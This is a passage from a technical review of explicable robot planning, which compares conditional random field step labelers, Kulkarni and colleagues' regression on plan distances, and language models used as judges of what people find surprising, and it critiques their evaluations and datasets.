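For their test with inserted random actions, Gong and Zhang recruited two groups of 20 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. One group judged the robot without announcements, and the other saw written announcements along with the robot's actions. Each person assessed 16 scenarios, for a total of 320 assessments per group. The average number of questionable actions per plan fell from 3.03 without announcements to 2.48 with them, or by 18%. If participants caught every random action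 (1.75 per plan on average), the number of valid actions they marked fell from 1.28 to 0.73 per plan, or by 43%.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this result. Gong and Zhang do not report a significance test or how much individual participants varied, and with 20 people per group, a few unusually suspicious participants could shift the average noticeably. The averages also combine valid and random actions. If the announcements made people more trusting in general, some of the drop could come from random actions they failed to notice.

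The study also mainly tests the announcements and provides little evidence of the labeler's accuracy. Almost any sensible explanation might make people less critical, even one given before every action or at fixed times. Gong and Zhang did not compare their method with such alternatives, nor did they compare the skip-chain with a linear chain. They could have tested the labeler more directly by checking whether the steps that the group without announcements marked as questionable were the ones to which the model gave an empty label.

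### Has anything replaced CRFs?

Zhang and colleagues planned to try more general CRFs and LSTMs, which are neural networks that carry information from one step of a sequence to the next. Jagannatha and Yu (2016), working on text, had already combined such networks with CRFs to find mentions of medicines and side effects in health records. They also built an approximate skip-chain version.

Nobody seems to have published a similar model for predicting which steps of a robot's plan people will find strange, although one would be easy to overlook in a small field. Zakershahrak and Zhang still used a CRF in 2019, trained on 34 plan traces from people working with a simulated robot. The 2024 book by Sreedharan and colleagues presents learned step labels as the approach for a robot without access to the human's model. A lack of data may be part of the reason. The training set in the block-stacking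 study had only 23 different plans before renaming, and neural networks usually need many more examples.

More recent work has mostly handled unexpected robot behaviour in other ways. Wang and colleagues use a much simpler method to decide when a robot should explain itself. For each action, the robot keeps a set of actions that the user expects to come next. If its next action is not in the set, it explains the action and adds it to the set. The robot can keep separate sets for different users and needs no labelled plans. However, the method considers only the previous action, so it uses even less history than a linear chain. The robot also explains each unexpected transition only once. For example, after explaining why it went to the dishwasher before clearing the table, it will not explain that move again, even if the reason is different next time.

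*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* measures the gap between the robot's model and an explicit model of the user's expectations, so it needs that user model instead of step labels. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) uses foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) to explain an assistive robot's unexpected behaviour and suggest how to recover from it. This method helps after the user has been surprised, whereas a labeler is meant to predict the surprise while the robot can still choose another plan.

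The closest thing to a replacement is to ask a language model what a person would think. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested this with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*. They wrote 20 short descriptions of robot behaviour. For five of them, they asked whether a human observer would find the plan explicable, and for the rest they asked about legibility, predictability and deliberately ambiguous behaviour. They put the same questions to 100 people. With the original wording, GPT-4's answers were similar to people's. But people found its reasoning about explicability less convincing, rating it 3.47 out of 5 on average, compared with 4 or more for the other kinds of behaviour.

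GPT-4 did much worse when Verma and colleagues changed the descriptions. In one test, they added that the observer could not see the robot, so the correct answer was "can't say". GPT-4 got only one of the 20 cases right. Of 20 people who watched a blurred video of a robot in one of these situations, 75% answered correctly. Both language models date from 2023, so these failures are not good evidence about current models.

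Even the good results with the original wording do not show that GPT-4 could replace a labeler. GPT-4 judged whole plans and did not identify which steps were strange. Some descriptions also included what the observer expected. In one, a robot had to cross a grid, and the description included the route the observer expected and the fact that she did not know about the obstacles in the way. GPT-4 only had to notice that the robot had taken a different route, whereas a labeler has to learn people's expectations from the labels they give.

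## How does a regression on plan distances predict people's scores?

Kulkarni and colleagues use a written version of the human's model to generate the plan that the observer expects. They measure how far the robot's plan is from it, rather than predicting a label for each step, and then only have to learn how much people mind the difference.

A regression uses people's scores to fit a rule that predicts a score from three distances between the plans. Kulkarni and colleagues call this rule the "explicability distance", but higher values are better because it predicts explicability scores.

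The regression has only three inputs, all between 0 and 1, whereas a conditional random field needs a weight for every test on a square, object or action. The regression is therefore more practical to train on a few dozen plans. But it predicts one number for the whole plan, so it cannot show which step people found strange, even though they scored every step.

### Choosing the expected plan

Kulkarni and colleagues assume that people expect any plan that is optimal in the human's model, and there may be several. If a robot has to deliver parcels to three offices and the order does not affect the cost, there are six optimal plans. A comparison with just one of them could make a perfectly sensible plan look odd. In the 2019 version of the work by Kulkarni and colleagues, the robot's plan $\pi_R$ is therefore compared with the closest plan in the set $E$ of expected plans:

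$$\pi_H^{*} = \arg\min_{\pi_H \in E} \big[\delta_A + \delta_C + \delta_S\big]$$

Here $\delta_A$, $\delta_C$ and $\delta_S$ are the action, causal-link and state-sequence distances between $\pi_R$ and $\pi_H$. The published formula puts their sum inside the symbol for the length of a vector, which has no effect on a single positive number. If the researchers meant the square root of the sum of squares, the choice of expected plan could change. For example, one expected plan might have distances of 0, 0 and 0.9 from the robot's plan, and another might have three distances of 0.35. The first is closer under the plain sum (0.9 against 1.05), but the second is closer under the square root (0.61 against 0.9).

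Choosing the closest plan can underestimate how much the robot's plan differs from what a person expected. Someone who expected one order of offices may be surprised by another, but the method would record no difference. The plain sum also gives the three distances equal weight before the regression has estimated which of them matter to people. The set of expected plans can also be large, since eight offices can be visited in 40,320 different orders.

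### Three plan distances

The distances come from research with a different purpose. In *Domain Independent Approaches for Finding Diverse Plans*, Srivastava, Nguyen and colleagues (2007) wanted planners to offer several different plans for the same goal, for example so that a backup would be unlikely to fail for the same reason as the original. In *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011) developed the formulas further for planners that do not know the user's preferences. They assumed that a user is less likely to equally like two plans that differ in these basic ways.

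Action distance compares the sets of actions in two plans. If $A_R$ is the set of actions in the robot's plan and $A_H$ is the set in the expected plan, then

$$\delta_A = 1 - \frac{|A_R \cap A_H|}{|A_R \cup A_H|}$$

The fraction is the number of actions that appear in both plans, divided by the number that appear in at least one. The distance is 0 if the plans contain the same actions and 1 if they have none in common. Order and repetition make no difference.

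A causal link connects an action that makes a fact true with a later action that needs it. For example, unlocking a door makes it possible to open the door. If $C_R$ and $C_H$ are the sets of causal links in the two plans, the distance has the same form:

$$\delta_C = 1 - \frac{|C_R \cap C_H|}{|C_R \cup C_H|}$$

State-sequence distance compares the situation after each step of one plan with the situation after the same step of the other. Let $s_k^R$ and $s_k^H$ be the sets of facts that hold after step $k$, and let the robot's plan have $n$ steps and the expected plan $n'$, with $n \geq n'$. (If the expected plan is longer, they swap places.) Then

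$$\delta_S = \frac{1}{n}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{n'} \Delta(s_k^R, s_k^H) + n - n'\Big], \qquad \Delta(s,s') = 1 - \frac{|s \cap s'|}{|s \cup s'|}$$

Each step beyond the end of the shorter plan counts as a complete mismatch.

Kulkarni and colleagues apply the formulas to their maze, where the observer expects a direct route of four moves and the robot takes six to avoid the glass floors. Together, the two routes contain seven different moves, three of which they share, so the action distance is 4/7. They contain seven different causal links and share only one, so the causal-link distance is 6/7. The state-sequence distance is 4/5, or 5/6 if the arrival at the goal is counted. The state-sequence distance is high partly because the robot reaches the last two squares of the expected route two moves late, so the formula does not count them as matches.

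### A lane change with a late signal

In a simpler case from the study, an autonomous car moves to the left lane in three sideways steps and only then switches on its indicator. The observer expects the same four actions with the indicator first. Because both plans contain the same actions, the action distance is 0 and does not capture the problem, which is their order.

The causal-link distance depends on what each model requires. Suppose the human's model requires the indicator to be on before the first sideways move, while the robot model lets the car move without it. The expected plan then has three links:

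- switching on the indicator allows the first move
- the first move allows the second
- the second move allows the third

The robot's plan has only the two links between moves, so the plans share two of three links and the distance between them is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

For the state-sequence distance, suppose each state consists of only the car's position and whether the indicator is on. Position 0 is the right lane and position 3 is the left lane.

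| After step | Robot's plan | Expected plan | Distance between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | position 1, off | position 0, on | 1 |
| 2 | position 2, off | position 1, on | 1 |
| 3 | position 3, off | position 2, on | 1 |
| 4 | position 3, on | position 3, on | 0 |

The average is 3/4.

These numbers depend on details unrelated to the car's behaviour. If the human's model requires the indicator for every sideways move, the expected plan has two more links, and the causal-link distance rises to 3/5. Nguyen and colleagues also count links from the starting situation and to the goal. With those added to the original example, the plans share four of five links, and the distance falls to 1/5. The state-sequence distance falls from 3/4 to 1/2 if the states include two more facts that hold throughout both plans, such as that the car is within the speed limit and that a police car is parked nearby.

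A regression can adjust to such choices if the researchers make the same ones for every plan. But a distance of 0.3 may still mean something quite different in one domain than in another.

In this example, the indicator is required only in the human's model. With the robot's model alone, both plans would have the same two causal links, so the causal-link distance would be 0. The states would still differ, but that difference wouldn't identify the late signal as a broken rule.

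### Differences that people may not care about

Suppose another car signals first, waits for one step and then changes lanes. Few people would object to this, yet its state-sequence distance from the expected plan is 0.6, not far below the 0.75 for the late signal. The pause puts every later state one step behind, and the extra step at the end counts as a complete mismatch. Nguyen and colleagues also give a version of the formula that assumes the shorter plan stays in its final state. This reduces the distance for the pause to 0.4 but leaves the late signal at 0.75, because the late-signal plan and the expected plan both have four steps.

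| Plan compared with the expected one | Action | Causal link | State sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves, then signals | 0 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Signals, pauses, then moves | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Avoids the glass floors in the maze | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

In the first two rows, the causal links best separate the broken rule from the harmless pause. A different measure may be more useful in other cases, which is a reason to learn from people how to combine the measures. Srivastava and colleagues describe two plans that pass through the same states using mostly different actions. Their state-sequence distance is 0, but their action distance is 0.8. An observer who cares only about results would find the plans alike, but one who cares how the robot works might not.

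All three distances can also miss what people have in mind when they compare plans. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of two 15-step plans for moving crates that differ only in which truck they use. Abdelwahed and colleagues consider the plans equivalent, but nine actions in each involve the truck, so the action distance is 0.75. Another pair of plans has the same actions but delivers the crates in a different order. Their action distance is 0, although Abdelwahed and colleagues think anyone watching both would find them clearly different.

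They propose comparing when each plan achieves each part of the goal. This makes the plans with different trucks identical and separates the plans with different delivery orders. But their examples rest on their own intuitions about similarity, and a person who expected truck 0 might well notice truck 1. In *Measuring Plan Diversity*, Goldman and Kuter also describe "pathologies" in existing measures and propose a distance based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object.

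Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their three distance measures lack certain mathematical properties, but consider them good general measures of how plans differ. The regression can correct for some of the measures' faults by giving little weight to a misleading distance. However, if two plans have the same three distances, they get the same predicted score, even if people react to them differently.

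### The training data

For the car study, Kulkarni and colleagues generated 40 plans for 16 planning problems, with both explicable and inexplicable behaviour. They recruited 20 people with driving licences. Nineteen judged eight plans each and one judged seven, for a total of 159 judgments, or about four per plan. The score for each judgment was the share of actions that the person marked as explicable.

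A researcher wrote the human's model from the majority answers to the drivers' questionnaire, and its actions did not always match those in the robot's model. For instance, the robot's model had three actions for waiting at a stop sign, while the human's model had only one. The researchers had to specify which actions corresponded, because otherwise the formulas would have counted a difference in names as a difference in behaviour.

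The 159 judgments give the regression at most 40 different sets of inputs, because the distances depend on the plan and not on the person judging it. Suppose four people judge the car with the late signal. Three object only to the indicator and give the plan 0.75, while the fourth also objects to every move made without a signal and gives it 0. The regression gets the same three distances for all four judgments, so it has to predict the same score for each. The prediction that minimises squared error is their average, 0.56, which is not close to anyone's score.

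The second study involved a robot that delivered parcels, electronic devices and drinks. An expert wrote both models. The human's model assigned a higher cost to actions that might look risky, such as carrying a drink and an electronic device on the same tray, where the drink could spill. The robot would therefore tend to carry them separately in a plan that was optimal in this model.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the delivery data. It reports 20 plans for each of 13 problems, with two people labelling each plan, but a total of only 40 training samples. Twenty plans per problem would make 260 plans and 520 judgments. The researchers probably meant 20 plans altogether, some of them for the same problem, which would give 40 samples. The regression would then have had at most 20 different sets of distances to learn from.

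### From three distances to a score

The simplest way to combine the distances is a linear regression:

$$\hat{e} = b_0 + b_1\delta_A + b_2\delta_C + b_3\delta_S$$

Here $\hat{e}$ is the predicted explicability score, and training finds the values of $b_0$ to $b_3$ that minimise the squared error. Ridge regression uses the same formula but also penalises large coefficients, which can make them more stable when the inputs tend to rise and fall together. These distances probably do, because Srivastava and colleagues found that plans chosen for their different actions usually had different states and causal links too.

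Kulkarni and colleagues also tried three methods based on decision trees. A decision tree divides the plans into groups with a series of tests, such as whether the causal-link distance is above 0.2, and predicts the average score in each group. AdaBoost trains a series of models, usually small trees, each giving more weight to the examples that earlier ones predicted badly. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each trained on a random sample of the data and choosing each test from a random selection of the inputs.

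The researchers compared the methods by $R^2$, the share of the variation in people's scores that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (e_i - \hat{e}_i)^2}{\sum_i (e_i - \bar{e})^2}$$

Here $e_i$ is the score in judgment $i$, $\hat{e}_i$ is the predicted score, and $\bar{e}$ is the average score. Perfect predictions give 100%, and always predicting the average gives 0%.

| Method | $R^2$, car | $R^2$, delivery robot |
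|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 50.20% | not reported |
| Ridge regression | 53.66% | 31.42% |
| AdaBoost | 61.31% | 66.99% |
| Decision tree | 74.79% | 39.69% |
| Random forest | 90.45% | 75.29% |

The random forest did best in both domains. Its predictions for the car were off by an average of 0.044 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.145 for ridge regression. For the delivery robot, the average errors were 0.105 and 0.173. The car model's $R^2$ means that it explains 90% of the variation in people's scores, though Kulkarni and colleagues describe this as variation "in the features". The features are the plan distances, which are the model's inputs.

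Trees may do better because people's scores do not fall steadily as distance grows. Scores might drop sharply at the first broken rule and change little after that, which a tree can represent with a single test. A tree can also make the effect of one distance depend on another. A state-sequence distance of 0.6 may not matter if the causal links match, as with the car that pauses, but may matter a great deal if they don't. In the linear formula, an increase of 0.1 in one distance always changes the predicted score by the same amount.

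This flexibility is a problem when there are so few plans. With enough tests, a tree can put almost every training plan in its own group and reproduce the scores people gave. A forest reduces this problem by averaging many trees, but it doesn't guarantee that a plan further from the expected one gets a lower score. Its predictions also change in steps, so a planner may make a plan somewhat closer to the expected one without improving the predicted score.

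### Do the figures come from new data?

The forest could get a high $R^2$ on the training data just by memorising the scores. To rule this out, researchers normally set some data aside before training and measure the error on it. Kulkarni and colleagues describe $R^2$ as a measure of "goodness of fit" and report its value after training, without mentioning any held-out data.

For the car, ridge regression has a lower reported mean squared error than linear regression, at 0.0309 compared with 0.0332. Linear regression finds the lowest squared error that its formula can achieve on the data used to fit it. Ridge regression uses the same formula with an added penalty, so it cannot do better on those data. The errors may have been measured on other data, or the two methods may have had different inputs or settings. The paper does not give enough detail to tell which.

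Even a test on held-out judgments could be too easy. If the researchers set aside a random fifth of the car judgments, nearly all of the plans in that fifth would also have judgments in the training data. When one of a plan's four judgments is held out, the chance that the other three are too is less than 1%. The forest could then predict a score by reproducing the scores other people gave the same plan. Setting aside whole plans would prevent this, and setting aside whole planning problems would be an even stricter test.

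The 90% figure also implies that people agreed closely. The distances cannot explain why two people give the same plan different scores, so disagreement adds to the error. The forest's mean squared error for the car is 0.0063, or a typical error of about 0.08. If this error covers all the judgments, the scores for each plan must typically have been within about 0.08 of their average. In a ten-step plan, disagreeing about one step changes the score by 0.1. Such close agreement is possible if most of the plans were clearly normal or clearly odd, but it is a little surprising from drivers who were almost evenly split on two of the eight questions about how the car should behave.

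The delivery result is weaker and also uncertain. With 40 judgments, a held-out fifth would contain only eight scores, and one or two unusual ones could change $R^2$ considerably. The single decision tree also fell from 75% for the car to 40% for the delivery robot, which shows how much a method's performance can vary between these small datasets.

### Where does the human's model come from?

The main objection to this method is that it needs the human's model, which the robot usually cannot observe. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* criticizes the regression on these grounds. If a robot had an accurate model of what each observer expected, much of the problem of learning explicability would already be solved.

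Sreedharan and colleagues reply that the model of what users expect often comes from settled norms, and that most products already have some such model built in. In a search-and-rescue mission, the person and the robot may also start with the same information and differ only as the robot gathers more through its sensors. The robot could then keep a copy of the original model to represent what the person still believes.

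The reply is convincing for rules that nearly everyone knows. All 20 drivers agreed that the car must signal before changing lanes, so a designer could have written that rule without asking them. The delivery study also supports the reply somewhat, because the expert wrote the human's model from general expectations of similar robots and the distances still helped to predict people's scores. The car study is weaker evidence, because its model came from the same people whose scores the regression predicted. A designer who relied only on traffic rules might have written a model that fitted those people less well.

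The regression can make up for some errors in the written model. Suppose the model requires the robot to close every cupboard after use, but people don't expect it to. Plans that leave cupboards open would then be some distance from the expected plan but still get high scores, and the regression could learn to predict high scores at small distances. But it would also predict high scores when a small distance comes from something people do care about, such as a missing signal, because it has no information about the cause of a difference.

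Kulkarni and colleagues compared several regression methods but did not test how much the human's model contributed to the predictions. They could have measured distances from the robot's own cost-optimal plan and fitted the same regression to those. If the predictions had been nearly as good, the human's model would have added little. A regression on a simple feature such as plan length would also have been a useful comparison.

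Later work has often kept this assumption. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (2020) also takes the human's model as an input, which it uses to find changes to a robot's surroundings that make its behaviour more expected.

A fixed model also doesn't account for people learning from what they see. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* gives the example of someone who does not know that a robot can fly. Once she has seen it fly, she will expect it to fly again when that would help, but the regression would still compare the robot's plan with one in which it walks. The paper's method instead keeps a probability for each of several possible human models and updates these probabilities as the person watches the robot act. The robot then doesn't need to know which model is right, but a designer still has to list what people might misunderstand.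 Four possible misunderstandings give 16 candidate models, one for each combination, and each additional misunderstanding doubles the number.

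## Does a learned score hold on new problems and in new domains?

A score learned from people's labels is useful only if it also fits plans nobody has labelled. The difficulty depends on what changes after training. The robot may face a new problem of the same kind, such as the same rover with the boxes in other places, or a larger problem, such as a taller tower. The gap between the robot's model and the human's model may be wider, so that more of the robot's behavior looks strange. Or the robot may work in a different domain, with other actions and tasks.

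| What changes after training | Where researchers have tested it | Who or what judged the test plans |
|---|---|---|
| New problems of the same kind | rover, block stacking, car, delivery robot | a rule for the rover, people for the rest |
| Larger problems | block towers of up to five blocks, after training on three | people |
| A wider gap between the models | rover with up to six hidden goals, after training on up to three | a rule |
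| A different domain | nowhere, it seems | nobody |

For block stacking, the car and the delivery robot, the researchers asked people to judge plans for new problems, but did not report how close the predicted scores came to people's scores. The $R^2$ figures for the car and the delivery robot may measure fit to the training data. So only the rover's prediction error clearly comes from new problems, and in that domain a rule replaced human judgments.

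### The rover test

Zhang and colleagues generated problems on a four-by-four grid. Each had one to three each of boxes, storage areas and places to observe, all in random positions. The rover's public goal, which the imaginary observer knew, was to put a box in every storage area and observe every marked place. The rover also had hidden goals, extra squares it had to visit for reasons unknown to the observer. These made it wander, and adding more widened the gap between what it was doing and what the observer thought it was doing.

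The rule labelled each step by comparing two plans for the public goal, one starting from the rover's situation before the step and one from its situation after. If the second plan was no shorter than the first, the step got the empty label. If it was shorter, the label depended on which target was closest, whether the rover was carrying a box, and whether the step brought the rover nearer to that target. For example, a step got the label STORE if the rover was carrying a box and its closest target was a storage area. If two targets tied for closest, the label was empty. For the task expected next, the rule used the target that would be closest once the rover had finished the current task.

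Suppose a loaded rover is eight steps from completing the public goal. It drives towards a storage area, which leaves seven steps, so the label is STORE. It then turns away to visit a hidden goal, which leaves eight, so the label is empty. It drives back, which leaves seven, so the label is STORE. The score for these three steps is 2/3. Once the rover has completed the public goal, no steps towards it remain, so every further step gets the empty label.

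People may not label plans the way the rule does. The imaginary annotator in the nine-square example gave a similar return trip the empty label, but the rule could easily give it a task label because it looks back only one step. So a model that predicted the rule's labels perfectly might still be wrong about the labels people would give.

The researchers trained a CRF on 1,000 samples with one to three hidden goals, then tested it on 100 samples, raising the maximum number of hidden goals from one to six. The 1,000 training plans, at about 20 steps each, cover only about 20,000 of the domain's roughly $10^{20}$ possible states, so the test problems were almost certainly new to the model. Its predicted explicability and predictability scores were generally between 50% and 150% of the true scores, which were computed from the rule's labels. The number of hidden goals made little difference.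 Zhang and colleagues concluded that the method works whether the two models are similar or very different.

The test of a wider gap was milder than the highest setting of six suggests, because six was only the maximum number of hidden goals. If the number was equally likely to be anything from one up to the maximum, half of the samples at that setting would have had three or fewer, as in training, and only about a fifth of the samples across all six settings would have had more than any training sample. The gap also always came from hidden goals. A robot whose abilities or costs differ from what the observer believes might look strange in ways that a robot making extra stops does not.

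### How good is a prediction within 50%?

If a plan's true score is 0.6, a prediction within this range can be anything from 0.3 to 0.9. Two plans with true scores of 0.9 and 0.5 could get predictions of 0.45 and 0.75, and the planner would then prefer the worse one. The range guarantees the right order only when the higher true score is more than three times the lower, because half of the higher score must exceed one and a half times the lower.

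A model could stay within the range without learning anything. A constant guess of 0.75 would fall between 50% and 150% of any true score from 0.5 to 1. Scores below 0.5 were probably uncommon in this test, because a detour that leads away and back again loses a label on only about half of its moves. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the CRF with a constant guess, so the range alone is weak evidence that the model had learned the rule.

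On the other hand, errors do not spoil a ranking if they mostly go in the same direction. A model that gave each plan 70% of its true score would rank every plan correctly. Zhang and colleagues tested ranking more directly with a model trained on 1,900 samples. For each of 50 public goals, they generated 20 plans with different hidden goals and picked the plan with the highest predicted score. They repeated this at six settings, each with a different maximum number of hidden goals. The chosen plans had significantly higher true explicability than randomly chosen plans at every setting except the one with at most one hidden goal. For predictability, the difference was significant at three of the six settings.

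So the model learned something about which plans the rule favours, but a random choice is easy to beat. All 20 plans achieve the same public goal, so the shortest is probably one of those with the least wandering, and a robot can find it by counting steps. Comparing the model with simply choosing the shortest plan would have shown whether the learned score added anything. The true scores of the chosen plans also tended to fall as the number of hidden goals rose, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to training with no more than three hidden goals.

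Errors matter more when the score is read as an absolute number. If a plan's true score is 0.9 and the prediction is 0.45, its distance in the robot's objective rises from 0.1 to 0.55. With $\alpha = 10$ and each step adding 1 to the objective, this error would penalize the plan as much as 4.5 extra steps. Errors also affect fixed thresholds. In another part of their evaluation, Zhang and colleagues kept only problems where the ordinary planner's plan had a predicted score below 0.85. Errors of this size can make such a filter keep problems whose plans make perfect sense and exclude some whose plans do not.

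Some of the error may come from the model's features, which leave out where the rover has been. The rule depends on whether the rover has moved closer to a target, and the features often don't show which way it moved.

### Training on renamed objects

A CRF's weights are tied to particular objects, so what it learns about block A does not apply to block C. With only a few labelled plans, it can also learn coincidences. If block C appeared only in plans that people found strange, the CRF would give a new plan a lower score just for including block C.

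To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues copied their block-stacking plans with the block names swapped. For example, a plan to pick up A and put it on B becomes a plan to pick up C and put it on A, with the same labels. There are 720 ways to assign six names to six blocks, which let the researchers turn 23 plans into about 15,000 training samples, or roughly 650 per plan. Zakershahrak and Zhang likewise added 1,000 renamed traces for each problem in the disaster-site study.

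Renaming blocks so that every name appears equally often in every role gives the model no basis in the training data for treating one block differently from another. But the 15,000 samples contain no more human judgment than the original 23 plans. If an annotator labelled one step carelessly, the training data repeat the mistake about 650 times. The copies also weaken the effect of the penalty on large weights, which stays the same while the rest of the training objective grows about 650-fold. Unless the researchers adjust for this, the model's predictions become more confident without better evidence.

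Some names also carry information. Block names are arbitrary, but square 4 on a map is always next to square 5. Shuffling the names of squares would prevent the model from using them to learn which squares are neighbours. Zakershahrak and Zhang do not specify which symbols they swapped.

Renaming objects lets a model apply the same judgments to any block or box within a domain. It does not help in a new domain, because the actions are different too (for example, changing lanes instead of stacking blocks).

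### What could carry over to another domain?

| Method | What stays the same | What each new domain needs |
|---|---|---|
| CRF | the formula for the score, the empty label | task names, features, labelled plans |
| Regression on plan distances | the three distance formulas | a human's model, matching action names, people's scores |
| Sets of expected next actions | the check against the set | the sets themselves |
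| Language model | the whole model | a description of the plan in words |

Almost nothing a CRF learns about a rover can help with block stacking, because its weights are tied to facts such as "the rover is on square 4" and tasks such as COLLECT, which do not exist in that domain. The formula that turns labels into a score is easier to reuse. It only counts empty labels, so it works for any set of tasks. Zhang and colleagues call it "domain independent" in the published paper, although their preprint had called it "domain specific".

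Better features could make the labeler less dependent on the domain. The motion and interaction features that Zhang and colleagues proposed, such as how smoothly a robot moves and how close it is to people, mean much the same in a kitchen as in a warehouse. The rover's labelling rule suggests another feature, which is whether a step shortens the remaining plan. A planner can compute this in any domain, and people may well use something similar to decide whether a step makes sense. In the rover test, this feature would have given the model most of the answer because the labels came from that rule, but it would be fair to use with labels from people.

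Plan distances look more promising because they are always three numbers between 0 and 1. A regression on them may also carry over. Suppose the robot replaces one action in an expected plan of $N$ steps, and people object only to that step. The action distance is then $2/(N+1)$ and the score drops by $1/N$. For a plan of four steps, the distance is 0.4 and the drop is 0.25. For 20 steps, they are 0.095 and 0.05. The drop is a little over half the distance in both cases, so a regression fitted to short plans would be roughly right for long ones.

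A learned score carries over to a new domain only if people mind the same kinds of difference in both domains. The action distance stays at zero when only the order of actions changes, whether a car signals too late or a robot delivers two parcels in the other order. Drivers object to the late signal, but office workers may not care which parcel comes first. Kulkarni and colleagues fitted separate regressions for the car and the delivery robot, and did not report testing either on the other domain. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still describes explicable planning in terms of this regression on annotated plans.

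Wang and colleagues' sets of expected next actions are also tied to one robot's list of actions, but some of the reasons they give for an expectation are more general. For example, people expect a robot to go through a door after opening it because the two actions usually occur together, and a program could learn many such pairs from ordinary text.

### Language models as judges

A language model has already learned from text about many domains, so researchers can ask it about a new one without collecting labels. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 short descriptions of robots in jobs such as nurse, security guard and restaurant host, and asked it to rate how surprising each robot's behaviour was from 0 to 7. The rank correlation between its ratings and people's was 0.86. The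 researchers also reworded the descriptions, in case GPT-4 had seen the published ratings in training. The average correlation across surprise, intention and desirability fell only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.81.

This is the best evidence so far that one model can predict surprise in many settings. But the descriptions covered single acts, not the steps of a plan. GPT-4 also sometimes gave the maximum rating of 7 to behaviour that people found only somewhat surprising, so its ratings were more useful for ranking behaviours than as absolute scores.

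People's surprise at the same behaviour can differ depending on whether a robot or a human does it. When Wachowiak and colleagues compared these differences with GPT-4's, the correlation was only 0.03, because GPT-4 tended to give the robot and the human the same rating. Its ratings seem to reflect how surprising an act would be from anyone, which is a problem for explicability because that depends on what people expect of a robot. GPT-4 also did worse with video. It described only half of the clips correctly, and when a robot moved its arm inefficiently or took a poor route, it described the robot as succeeding and didn't mention the flaw. These versions of GPT-4 date from 2023 and early 2024, and current models may well do better.

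It can also be hard to decide which answers a model should be compared with, as the five domains in the study by Verma and colleagues show. Twenty people in each domain decided whether one plan was explicable. Only 44 of the 100 gave the answer the researchers considered correct, fewer than the 50 expected from guessing. The share ranged from 30% for a robot that carries blocks to 60% for a rover in a grid. On the other kinds of behaviour, people gave the expected answer at least three-quarters of the time. The wording may be partly responsible, since the description of the grid mentioned obstacles that people then had to ignore. Whatever the reason, a model that agreed with the researchers in all five domains would have disagreed with most of the people.

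More recent models can also be wrong about what people find strange. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) gave five language models transcripts of 25 older adults talking to a robot. The models' ratings of how much people enjoyed the conversation correlated with people's own at 0.46 to 0.72, but their ratings of how comfortable people felt, based on a question about whether the conversation felt strange, correlated negatively, at −0.44 to −0.67. Lockwood and colleagues think the models treated people's interest in the conversation as a sign of comfort. This result does not apply directly to robot plans, because feeling strange while talking to a robot is different from finding its plan strange, but it suggests that researchers should check a model's ratings against people's before using them as labels.

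### The missing test

No published study seems to have trained an explicability score in one domain and tested it in another, whether with a CRF, a regression, a pretrained text encoder or a fine-tuned language model. Kulkarni and colleagues could have run a small version of this test without new labels, because people had marked actions as explicable or inexplicable in both the car and delivery domains. They could have fitted the regression to the 159 car judgments and used it to predict the delivery scores, then done the reverse.

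A more convincing test would need people's labels for perhaps five or six domains. Researchers would train on all but one, test on the one they left out, and repeat for each domain. They would report how well the model ranks plans for the same problem separately from its average error, since a score can be accurate enough to choose between plans but too inaccurate to compare against a threshold. They would also compare the model with simple baselines: the average score from the training domains, a count of the steps beyond the shortest plan, and a language model that reads a description of the plan but hasn't been trained on the labels. Agreement between annotators would show how accurate any prediction could be.

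Training a separate model on 5, 10 or 20 labelled plans from the new domain would also help. If the model trained on other domains did no better than one trained on five of those plans, transfer would save researchers very little work.

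## How does a planner use the score, and do people find its plans more expected?

Even a rough score can be useful, because a planner only needs it to find a plan that looks less strange than the lowest-cost one. Researchers have used the score in three ways. The robot can score several finished plans and pick one, use the score as a guide while it builds a single plan, or keep searching for better-scoring plans until it has covered every plan within a cost limit.

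### Picking from finished plans

In plan selection, an ordinary planner first produces a set of candidates, such as every plan that costs at most 10% more than the optimal one. Zhang and colleagues run the labeler on each candidate, compute a score from the predicted labels, and choose the plan with the highest score. As in training, the labeler gets complete plans with the state after every step.

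However, the robot can only choose from the plans it has. Twenty efficient plans for darkening a room might all end with the robot parked at the window and differ only slightly in route. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest using plan distances to generate candidates that differ from one another.

In the rover test of plan selection, each of the 20 candidate plans for a public goal had its own hidden goals, so picking the best plan partly meant picking the most convenient set of extra stops. A robot that has to make particular stops can't choose its stops this way, so it would probably gain less from plan selection than the rover did.

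### Guiding the search

Zhang and colleagues consider it more efficient to use the score during planning. They modified FastForward (FF), a planner that builds a plan forwards from the initial state. At each point, FF lists the states the robot could reach with one more action and estimates how far each is from the goal. This estimate is called a heuristic.

FF makes the estimate by solving an easier version of the remaining problem, in which actions never make a fact false. The solution is called a relaxed plan. Suppose the rover is on square 4 and has to observe squares 1 and 7, which are on opposite sides of it. It needs five steps: drive to 1, observe, drive back to 4, drive to 7, and observe. In the relaxed version, the rover is on both squares 1 and 4 after driving to 1, so it can drive from 4 to 7 without going back and needs only four steps.

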